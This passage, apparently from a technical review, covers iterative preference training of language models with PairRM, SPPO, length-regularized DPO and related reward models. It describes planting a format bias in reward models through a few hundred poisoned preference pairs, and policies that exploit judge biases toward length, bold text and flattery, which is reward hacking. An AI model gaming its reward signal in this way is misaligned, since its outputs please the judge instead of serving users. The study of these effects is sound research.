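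PairRM may not have processed the longer answers in full. English text has roughly 4 to 4.5 characters per token, so an answer of 2,736 characters takes an estimated 610 to 680 tokens. With its limit of 412 tokens per answer, PairRM would process only 60% to 68% of such an answer, but nearly all of an average answer from the original Mistral. The 2,736-character answer would fit completely if Snorkel's code let answers use the space left by short prompts, but Snorkel's description of the recipe doesn't give this setting. Under the 412-token limit, PairRM could not have directly rewarded anything beyond about 1,650 to 1,850 characters, so growth past that point would need another cause.

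Longer answers can also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that language-model judges favour answers with more information, as long as the extra material doesn't make the answer less desirable in other ways. A prompt designed to add useful information raised GPT-4's AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70%. A length correction may therefore remove some of the score earned by content that readers would want.

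### Planting a format bias on purpose

Snorkel's run cannot show how much of the change came from the ranker, because nobody controlled what PairRM had learned. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by deliberately introducing a bias toward bold text and lists into a reward model and tracking its effect on the policy. These features are easy to count, and a policy can add them without improving an answer's content.

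They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one answer had a clearly higher rating, and removed the pairs containing the format under study. They then added a few pairs of nearly identical answers, with the formatted version always marked as preferred. Even 0.7% of the full dataset is only about 500 pairs. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the mixtures and tested each on 200 pairs per format, where the two answers in a pair differed only in formatting. A reward model with no format bias would choose the formatted answer about half the time.

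| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of one format | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% of one format | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% of one format | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Each figure in the middle rows comes from a reward model with only that format planted. About 100 pairs were enough to turn almost no list bias into a strong one. Bold needed more pairs, but its bias eventually became stronger than the list bias.

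Best-of-n sampling brought the bias into the answers without any training. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model with planted pairs for both formats to select from up to 256 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model without planted pairs also increased both shares, but generally by less.

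For iterative DPO, they started with a policy that rarely wrote in bold. As Snorkel had, they divided UltraFeedback's prompts into three sets of 20,000 and updated the reference policy each round. For comparison, they also did a run in which the same reward model labelled the starting policy's answers to all 60,000 prompts at once. They also tested PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

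| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO in a single pass | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

With the same number of prompts, iteration made bold text more than six times as common as a single pass did. A rough calculation shows why. If 0.37% of answers contain bold, the chance of finding at least one among five samples is about 1.8%, so the reward model can compare bold and plain answers for only about 370 of the first 20,000 prompts. After the first round, the policy was about as biased as the one trained in a single pass, with bold in 4.2% of answers, so the reward model can make that comparison for about 3,900 of the next 20,000 prompts. A single pass doesn't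 get this increase because all its answers come from the starting policy.

The length-controlled win rate tripled during the same run. Part of that rise could come from format bias in the benchmark, which corrects only for length. In Zhang and colleagues' test pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 80% of the time and the plain one 1% of the time, and called the rest ties. In one example, adding bold to a correct trigonometry solution made GPT-4 prefer it to a slightly more rigorous one. But accuracy on GSM8K also improved, and bold text doesn't change a numerical answer. The policy seems to have learned something useful while also exploiting the reward model.

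Two details limit what the experiment shows about planted data. The headline figure of under 1% applies to biasing the reward model, whereas planted pairs made up 2.1% of the reward model's data in the main iterative run. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report the same iterative run with an unaltered reward model. A comparison model started from the same policy but used a reward model trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary data can evidently produce the same habit.

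One remedy is to remove formatted answers from the reward model's training data, but this deleted 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section fell from 85.1% to 81.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the reward model to produce two scores whose sum predicts the preference, with a penalty that pushes the formatting signal into one score and out of the other. This reduced how often the model chose bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy on reasoning rose to 89.7%. They used the corrected model to re-rank existing chatbots, so their results don't show how training against it would change a policy.

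### Style biases in newer preference models

Better accuracy on benchmarks has not removed these biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then rewrote each result again to remove the exaggerated feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

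The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time, but people chose the lists about as often. A strong preference for a format is therefore not always an error, and the 50% standard in Zhang and colleagues' test may be too strict for lists.

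The training data favored jargon only slightly. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models greatly exaggerated this tendency. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

A stronger language model would not necessarily be a safer judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The test used only single questions in English, so the rates could differ in longer conversations, where flattery can build up.

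Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, because the new pairs overcorrected the models.

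### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and correct for length in the policy's training loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' method, iterative length-regularized DPO, adds one term to the standard loss:

loss = −log σ( β · m + α · (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) ).

Here m is the usual DPO margin, which measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lengths are in tokens, and α was 0.02 in the experiments.

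If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the new term adds 1 inside σ. The loss at the start of training is then 0.31 instead of 0.69, and the pair has less influence on the policy. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the loss is 1.31, and the pair initially has about 2.7 times as much weight in the policy update as the first pair. A pair whose preferred answer is 200 tokens longer has almost no influence. The penalty never reverses the judge's choice, so training still favours the longer answer in these pairs, but more weakly.

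The test used OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter policy, and Starling-RM-34B, a reward model nearly five times its size. The reward model was trained on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. The first round trained the policy on Nectar's two top-ranked answers to each prompt, with no length penalty. In the next two rounds, the policy wrote two answers per prompt, the reward model chose between them, and a length penalty applied.

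| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, first round's data only | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers averaged about 5,600 characters after three rounds, with pointless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. With the penalty, they averaged 2,045 characters, almost exactly the length of the reference answers. The penalty lowered the raw win rate by seven points but raised the corrected win rate by five.

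The unpenalised run also shows a weakness in the benchmark's length correction. The run's length-controlled win rate was nearly 16 points higher than that of single-round DPO, even though its answers were repetitive and its results on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench were worse. A rising length-controlled score is therefore weak evidence of improvement when answers have grown this much.

Liu and colleagues also took the penalty's target length from the benchmark. They left the first round unpenalised because the best models on AlpacaEval averaged around 2,000 characters. The same α applies to every prompt, whether the user wants a one-word category or a detailed plan. The penalty also treats explanation and padding alike, because it is based on token count. Liu and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model to recognise verbosity.

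The length penalty also doesn't prevent the policy from using more bold text, flattery or jargon within the same length. Even with the penalty, single-round DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 65.8% by the third, although the answers had stopped getting longer.

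## Self-Play Preference Optimization: a game played before a small judge

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, May 2024) kept Snorkel's starting model, prompts and judge but replaced the DPO loss. The method, SPPO, treats training as a game between two copies of the policy and uses PairRM to pick the better answer. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.11% to 28.53% for Mistral-7B and from 22.92% to 38.77% for Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues concluded that SPPO had not overoptimised against PairRM, but in a later nine-round run, performance peaked in the third round and then declined.

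### Alignment as a game

Two language models play the game. Each writes an answer to the same prompt. If the judge prefers the first answer with probability p, the first player's payoff is p and the second's is 1 − p. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here a strategy is a policy, and the rules treat both players alike, so there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy. SPPO aims to find this policy, which on average wins at least half the time against any other.

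If the judge prefers one answer to all the others, the equilibrium policy always writes that answer. The game is more useful when preferences form a cycle. In the three-group example from Munos and colleagues, people prefer answer 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3. A policy that always writes answer 1 loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes answer 2. The equilibrium policy writes each answer a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time. A reward model scores all three answers equally, so its scores don't favor this mixture over any other policy.

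### The multiplicative-weights update

SPPO approaches the equilibrium with a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to games in 1999. In round t, the policy π_t plays against itself. The next policy gives more probability to answers that beat the current policy's answers:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · e^(η · w(y)).

Here w(y) is the win rate of answer y, the average probability that the judge prefers y to an answer from π_t. η sets the step size.

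Suppose a policy can write only three answers to a prompt and currently writes each a third of the time. The first three columns of numbers give the probability that the judge prefers the row's answer to the column's. An answer compared with itself gets 0.5.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Win rate | η(w − 1/2) at η = 1 | η(w − 1/2) at η = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
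| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +200 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −200 |

At η = 1, one update changes the probabilities from a third each to 40% for A, 33% for B and 27% for C. Repeating the update moves nearly all the probability to A. The win rates change with each update because A is increasingly compared with itself.

### Turning the update into a loss

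A language model can write far too many answers for anyone to update their probabilities one by one. SPPO therefore trains the network to approximate the update. Taking logarithms gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η · w(y) − log Z,

where Z rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. Calculating Z exactly would require the win rate of every possible answer. DPO avoids a similar term by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. Wu and colleagues instead replace log Z with the constant η/2 and penalise the squared error:

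loss = ( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (w(y) − 1/2) )².

The first term, the log-ratio, measures how much more likely the answer has become during the round. The second term is the target for the log-ratio, shown in the last two columns of the table. The target is positive if the answer wins more than half the time and negative if it wins less than half.

In the example, the constant η/2 approximates log Z well when η is 1 (0.5 against a true value of 0.513), but it is much less accurate for large η. Wu and colleagues derive it by assuming that a coin flip decides the winner of each pair, with no consistent order among the answers. If the judge's preferences form a strict ranking, log Z is close to η when η is large. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 partly because human preferences can be inconsistent, and they suggest adjusting the constant for each dataset.

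### What limits a target of 200

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. A win rate of 0.7 then gives a log-ratio target of 200, and to reach it an answer would have to become e^200, or about 10^87, times as likely. Answer A cannot reach this target because it already has a probability of one third. It can become at most three times as likely, which limits its log-ratio to log 3, or about 1.1.

Real answers start with much lower probabilities, but their targets can still be out of reach. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, had the same Mistral model answer prompts and measured the log-probability it assigned to the answers that became the preferred ones, which averaged −107.8. Even if training made an answer with that log-probability certain, its log-ratio would reach only about 108. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so their log-ratios have more room to rise.

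The length of training probably limits how far the policy moves more than the target does. Each round makes one pass through about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 310 updates. The learning rate, which scales each update, is set to peak at only 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the published schedule describes the runs exactly, the rate never reaches that peak, because it rises gradually over the first 1.8 passes (10% of a scheduled 18) and each round ends after one.

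When the target is this far away, the loss mainly sets the direction and relative strength of the push on each answer's log-ratio. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the remaining distance, so if the log-ratio moves from 0 to 10 on the way to 200, the push weakens by only 5%. An answer with a win rate of 0.7 therefore gets about twice the push of one with 0.6 throughout the round. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline, a connection Wu and colleagues also derive.

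At η = 1,000, SPPO as run changes the policy much less than the exact update it is derived from. In the example, the exact update would give A nearly all the probability in one step and set B's log-ratio to about −199, whereas SPPO leaves B unchanged.

### How the loss differs from DPO and IPO

Wu and colleagues compare SPPO with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method designed to work without the Bradley–Terry formula. Let a be the log-ratio of the preferred answer divided by η, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected answer. If the judge is certain which answer is better, the losses are:

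- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

DPO always rewards widening the gap between a and b, but by less as the gap grows. IPO aims for a gap of exactly 1. SPPO does too, but it sets a separate target for each answer.

| Effect of training | a | b | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change yet | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preferred answer more likely, rejected answer less likely | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
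| Both answers less likely | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |

DPO and IPO treat the last two outcomes as equally good. But if both answers become less likely, the lost probability moves to other answers, which the judge may never have compared. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made rejected answers less likely but barely changed the probability of preferred ones.

SPPO also uses the strength of the judge's preference, which standard DPO discards. A response with a win rate of 0.55 gets a target of 50, while one with a win rate of 0.85 gets 350.

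### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium. They measure its distance from the equilibrium by matching it against the strongest possible challenger and subtracting its win rate from the challenger's. This gap is zero at equilibrium and shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if η does too, so making the gap ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the network can represent each exact update and that training finds it.

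The experiments run three rounds with a large, fixed η and test each round's policy instead of the average. This difference matters most when preferences form a cycle, because each policy can keep switching to the answer that beats the previous policy's preferred one while the average converges. Using the average would require storing every round's model, which *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives as a reason to seek guarantees for the final policy. The theorem therefore helps explain where the loss came from but does not predict how good the third-round policy will be.

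The equilibrium also depends on the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes these methods as first fitting a preference model to data, then looking for the equilibrium of the game that the model defines. With PairRM as the judge, the equilibrium policy is one that PairRM prefers to any alternative at least half the time. If PairRM overrates long answers, the equilibrium policy will tend to write them. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) likewise interprets SPPO as imitating the preference model.

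### How Wu and colleagues ran it

The runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback's prompts, divided into Snorkel's three sets of about 20,000. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy wrote five answers to each prompt.
2. PairRM compared the five with one another, and its average relative scores identified the best and the worst.
3. The same comparisons gave each of these two answers a win rate against all five, counting the comparison with itself as a tie.
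4. Training applied the squared loss to the two answers, and the resulting policy started the next round.

Because of the tie, an answer that is certain to beat the other four has a win rate of 0.9, so the highest possible target is 400.

PairRM was the only signal used to train the language model, although many of PairRM's own training labels came from GPT-4. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose the training settings, based on the average win rate it assigned on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. This kept stronger judges out of the tuning as well, but it can favour settings that exploit PairRM's errors.

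They also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO on Mistral with the same judge and tuning rule.

### Results

The first row is the original Mistral model, and each later row is the policy after one more round. Wu and colleagues gave no MT-Bench scores for IPO.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length (characters) | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 7.51 | 41.93% |
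| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 7.02 | 40.33% |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 7.06 | 39.95% |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 7.09 | 32.30% |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | – | 43.75% |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | – | 39.20% |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | – | 37.45% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 7.21 | 43.82% |
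| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 7.49 | 44.35% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 7.59 | 42.68% |

The three methods are within about one point of each other after the first round. SPPO's advantage comes mostly from later rounds, when it continues to improve while DPO and IPO decline. (The paper's text gives IPO a best length-controlled win rate of 25.45%, but the highest figure in its results table is 23.78%.)

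SPPO also mostly preserved the model's mathematical ability. DPO lost almost ten points on GSM8K over three rounds, including nearly eight in the last, while SPPO ended slightly above the original model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six tests with known answers, SPPO rose from 65.74% to 66.75% in the second round and then slipped to 66.40%. DPO fell to 64.52%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training towards PairRM's preferences may sometimes reduce general ability.

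The improvement was larger for Llama:

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 1,899 | 68.37% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 31.73% | 1,962 | 69.35% |
| SPPO, round 2 | 35.15% | 2,021 | 69.91% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 38.77% | 2,066 | 70.29% |

The corrected win rate rose by nearly 16 points while the answers grew only 9% longer, so length is unlikely to explain much of the gain. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, contributed most of the rise in the leaderboard average, while the GSM8K score fell by a point.

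The evidence that SPPO beats DPO is weaker than the evidence that it improves on its starting models. Snorkel's model used almost the same DPO recipe as Wu and colleagues' own DPO run but reached 26.39%, four points above that run's third round and about two-thirds of SPPO's lead over it. Snorkel's model also nearly matched SPPO on MT-Bench, although its answers were longer and its GSM8K accuracy was lower. Part of SPPO's apparent advantage may therefore reflect how well each team tuned DPO.

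On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 18.7%, 20.4% and 23.3% in its three rounds, compared with 20.7% for Snorkel's model. When Shen and colleagues compared the same two models, they measured 21.8% for SPPO and 20.7% for Snorkel, a lead of only about one point.

Another experiment suggests that SPPO gained little from comparing each answer with all five samples. Wu and colleagues repeated the Mistral run but estimated the win rates using only the best and worst answers. The length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 28.26%, almost the same as in the main run, and the answers averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163. PairRM still had to compare all five answers to select the pair, but the simpler estimate contains little information about how an answer would do against the policy's usual answers, which the game is supposed to measure. The experiments also don't separate prompts on which PairRM's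 preferences form a cycle, so they don't show how often the game's ability to handle cycles made a difference.

### Did SPPO avoid overoptimisation?

Wu and colleagues base their claim on best-of-16 sampling. If a policy has learned to exploit PairRM's errors, its highest-scoring answers may no longer be its best ones, and selecting them should stop helping. They found that it still helped:

| Policy | One answer | Best of 16 by PairRM | Gain (points) |
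|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 22.45% | 5.34 |
| Snorkel's model | 26.39% | 29.97% | 3.58 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 28.71% | 3.92 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 31.23% | 4.34 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 32.13% | 3.60 |

The figures are length-controlled win rates. They show that after three rounds of training the language model on PairRM's preferences, PairRM could still pick out answers that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge preferred.

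But Snorkel's model gained just as much from the same selection, despite its length bias and weaker mathematics. A policy can evidently learn its judge's faults and still pass this test. Style biases that the two judges share may also explain part of the gain.

The reruns of DPO and IPO provide clearer evidence of overoptimisation. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare the policies directly, it ranked each round's policy above the previous one for all three methods. Yet IPO's length-controlled win rate fell after its first round and DPO's after its second. PairRM also ranked IPO's third-round policy above SPPO's, while their win rates under the GPT-4 judge were 20.06% for IPO and 28.53% for SPPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers.

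SPPO's MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round, even though PairRM preferred the new policy. The score then rose to 7.49 and 7.59 in the next two rounds. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so random variation may account for some of it, as well as for the overall gain of 0.08.

The paper's sample answers also include some padding. One prompt is a question about Roman Brady, a soap-opera character, and includes the actors who played him and their dates. The original Mistral's answer lists these and adds one vague sentence. The third-round answer is more than twice as long and includes the claim that one actor "introduced new dimensions to the character", which has no basis in the prompt.

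### What happened after the third round

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, provided a more direct test by extending SPPO to nine rounds. Two members of their team had also worked on SPPO. They used Mistral and PairRM with SPPO's default settings:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38% | 27.43% | 1,909 |
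| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45% | 30.20% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93% | 30.11% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46% | 28.25% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The first three rounds reproduced Wu and colleagues' result, and their run happened to stop at the third round, where performance peaked. By the eighth round, the policy had lost about half of the gain it had made by the third. The win rate uncorrected for length peaked later, in the sixth round, probably because longer answers hid some of the decline.

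Tang and colleagues attribute the fall to overoptimisation. They did not report PairRM's score for each round, so it is unclear whether that score rose as quality fell. Training also ran for nine rounds with only three sets of prompts, so it must have reused some prompts, which may have contributed to the fall. Even so, the result weakens the claim that SPPO resists overoptimisation. As in Snorkel's run, nothing keeps later policies close to the starting model.

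Tang and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

new loss = SPPO loss + λ · (distance from the starting model).

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. KL divergence measures the distance and can be computed in two directions. Reverse KL penalises the policy for writing answers that are unlikely under the starting model. Forward KL penalises it for giving low probability to answers that the starting model would write. Reverse KL improved the win rate more, while forward KL made Mistral's answers shorter, so the penalty for Mistral combined the two.

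| Starting model | SPPO, round 3 | With KL penalty, round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53% | 35.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77% | 43.66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54% | 51.83% |

The Llama answers also grew from 2,066 to 2,504 characters, so length may contribute to that gain. Tang and colleagues compared several penalties and strengths on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark used for these results, so the advantage may be smaller on new questions.

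The penalty seems to do more than protect against PairRM's mistakes. On UltraFeedback validation prompts, PairRM preferred the penalised Mistral policy to SPPO's third-round policy 57% of the time. If the penalty only kept the policy from exploiting PairRM, PairRM would probably have preferred the unpenalised policy. The starting model may also have made training more stable and helped the policy find better answers by PairRM's standard. The penalised policy's answers were also more varied, whereas SPPO's became slightly more alike with each round.

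### Other tests of the method

Shen and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, achieved similar or better results without using a game. They kept a DPO-style loss but made two changes. One gives extra weight to pairs on which the reference policy and PairRM agree, and the other keeps the preferred answer likely. In their comparison, all policies learned from PairRM's rankings:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, SPPO | AlpacaEval, AIPO | Arena-Hard, SPPO | Arena-Hard, AIPO |
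|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 29.6% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.3% | 57.1% | 51.1% | 56.7% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. Shen and colleagues picked the round with the highest Arena-Hard score for each AIPO run, which somewhat favours AIPO on that benchmark. Still, a modified pairwise loss can do as well as SPPO with the same judge, so it is hard to attribute SPPO's gains specifically to the game.

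Their tests also support the choice of PairRM. They had Mistral answer 60,000 prompts and trained it once with DPO on each judge's rankings. Rankings from PairRM, a small model trained specifically to compare answers, led to a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%. The two general-purpose models led to lower rates: 21.0% when Mistral judged its own answers and 20.5% when the judge was Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger chat model. But further rounds made the answers much longer, and Shen and colleagues argue that a policy's own answers are often so alike that they are hard to rank even for a trained judge.

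A better judge may add little once the loss includes a KL penalty. When Tang and colleagues replaced PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise preference model, the result improved by only 0.44 points.

SPPO does not automatically improve a model in a new setting. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as both the benchmark's judge and the opponent. The policy ended at 31.28%, just below its starting score of 31.71%. Their run of a standard online version of DPO also ended below the starting model. They draw no conclusion about either method because of these results and because they tested only two learning rates and trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model.

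### How later methods changed the game

Tsai and colleagues mainly studied Direct Nash Optimization, another method based on the preference game. Its practical version uses a DPO-style loss and includes an answer from a stronger model among the candidates. The same Llama model's score rose from 31.7% to 45.3% when GPT-4o supplied that answer and rated all the candidates. In a separate set of experiments, removing GPT-4o's answers was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. SPPO's training uses neither answers nor ratings from a stronger model.

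Some researchers have addressed the mismatch between SPPO's theorem and its practice. RSPO adds a KL penalty, which gives the game a single equilibrium, and Tang and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches it under idealised conditions. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, published in 2025, also adds a penalty tied to a reference policy. According to Tsai and colleagues, it reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and using an openly available pairwise preference model as the judge. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* instead looks for guarantees without a penalty. This is difficult because preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria, while an earlier proof for a related update assumed only one.

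Another problem is that a policy learns only from the answers it writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative methods can explore too little, with losses that may grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Its method adds a term similar to supervised fine-tuning and a second policy that searches for strong opposing answers, which removes the exponential growth in the paper's analysis. With a fixed judge such as PairRM, however, wider exploration is also risky, because such a judge is most likely to get unfamiliar answers wrong.

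## The same loop with a stronger ranker: RLHF Workflow and the SimPO comparison

PairRM is weak on mathematics, code and safety, so a stronger ranker could plausibly train a better policy. Two projects give some idea of how much better. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an 8-billion-parameter reward model from open datasets and ran iterative DPO with it. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a new training loss, first used PairRM to label its training answers and then switched to ArmoRM, a reward model derived from Dong and colleagues' model.

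Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on PairRM's labels raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 40.3%. Using ArmoRM's labels instead raised it to 48.2%. By this measure, the small ranker produced almost two-thirds of the larger one's gain.

### A reward model from open data

Dong and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, could not afford human labels in every round, and Snorkel's result with PairRM encouraged them to train a substitute. They combined ten public datasets, removed about 10% of the data as noisy or meaningless, and kept about 849,000 preference pairs.

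| Source of the preferences | Datasets | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People | Anthropic HH-RLHF, Reddit votes, HelpSteer, PKU-SafeRLHF | 272,702 | 32% |
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, Capybara, OpenOrca, Argilla-Math | 526,107 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 6% |

They trained two judges on this mix, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One is an ordinary reward model. The other is a pairwise preference model that takes two answers labelled A and B and predicts a single letter as the next word. If the letters get probabilities p(A) and p(B), the model's estimated probability that answer A is better is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

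The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of other judges. UltraRM is the 13-billion-parameter reward model from the UltraFeedback project.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PairRM (0.4B) | 90.2% | 52.2% | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 96.4% | 55.5% | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| New reward model (8B) | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| New pairwise model (8B) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
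| ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 95.3% | 74.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% |

The pairwise model was clearly better only at reasoning. Dong and colleagues chose the reward model for the loop because it needs just one run per answer and because a length penalty is easy to subtract from its score.

### Sampling for exploration

The policy was a Llama-3-8B base model that Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned on instruction data. Each of three rounds used 20,000 new prompts. The policy generated half of its answers to each prompt at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, where a higher temperature makes the wording more random. Dong and colleagues give the number of answers per prompt as eight in one place and 16 in another. The answers that the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed the preference pair.

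The theory behind this design calls for two policies. One writes the best answers it can, given the comparisons so far. The other explores by differing from the first where quality is most uncertain, while staying close to it. That uncertainty has no exact formula for a neural network, so Dong and colleagues used the best and worst of n samples instead. Selecting the best of n answers keeps the KL divergence from the original policy below log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight answers and 1.8 for 16. The theory assumes that the labels reflect true preferences, which a learned judge cannot guarantee.

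Each round started from the latest policy, but the DPO loss always used the original fine-tuned model as its reference. The loss therefore discouraged total movement away from that original model, which Snorkel's loss did not.

### What improved and what fell

Dong and colleagues compared the result with ordinary DPO on the fixed answers in Nectar.

| Test | Starting policy | DPO on fixed answers | Iterative DPO |
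|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 10.2% | 22.5% | 31.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.2% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
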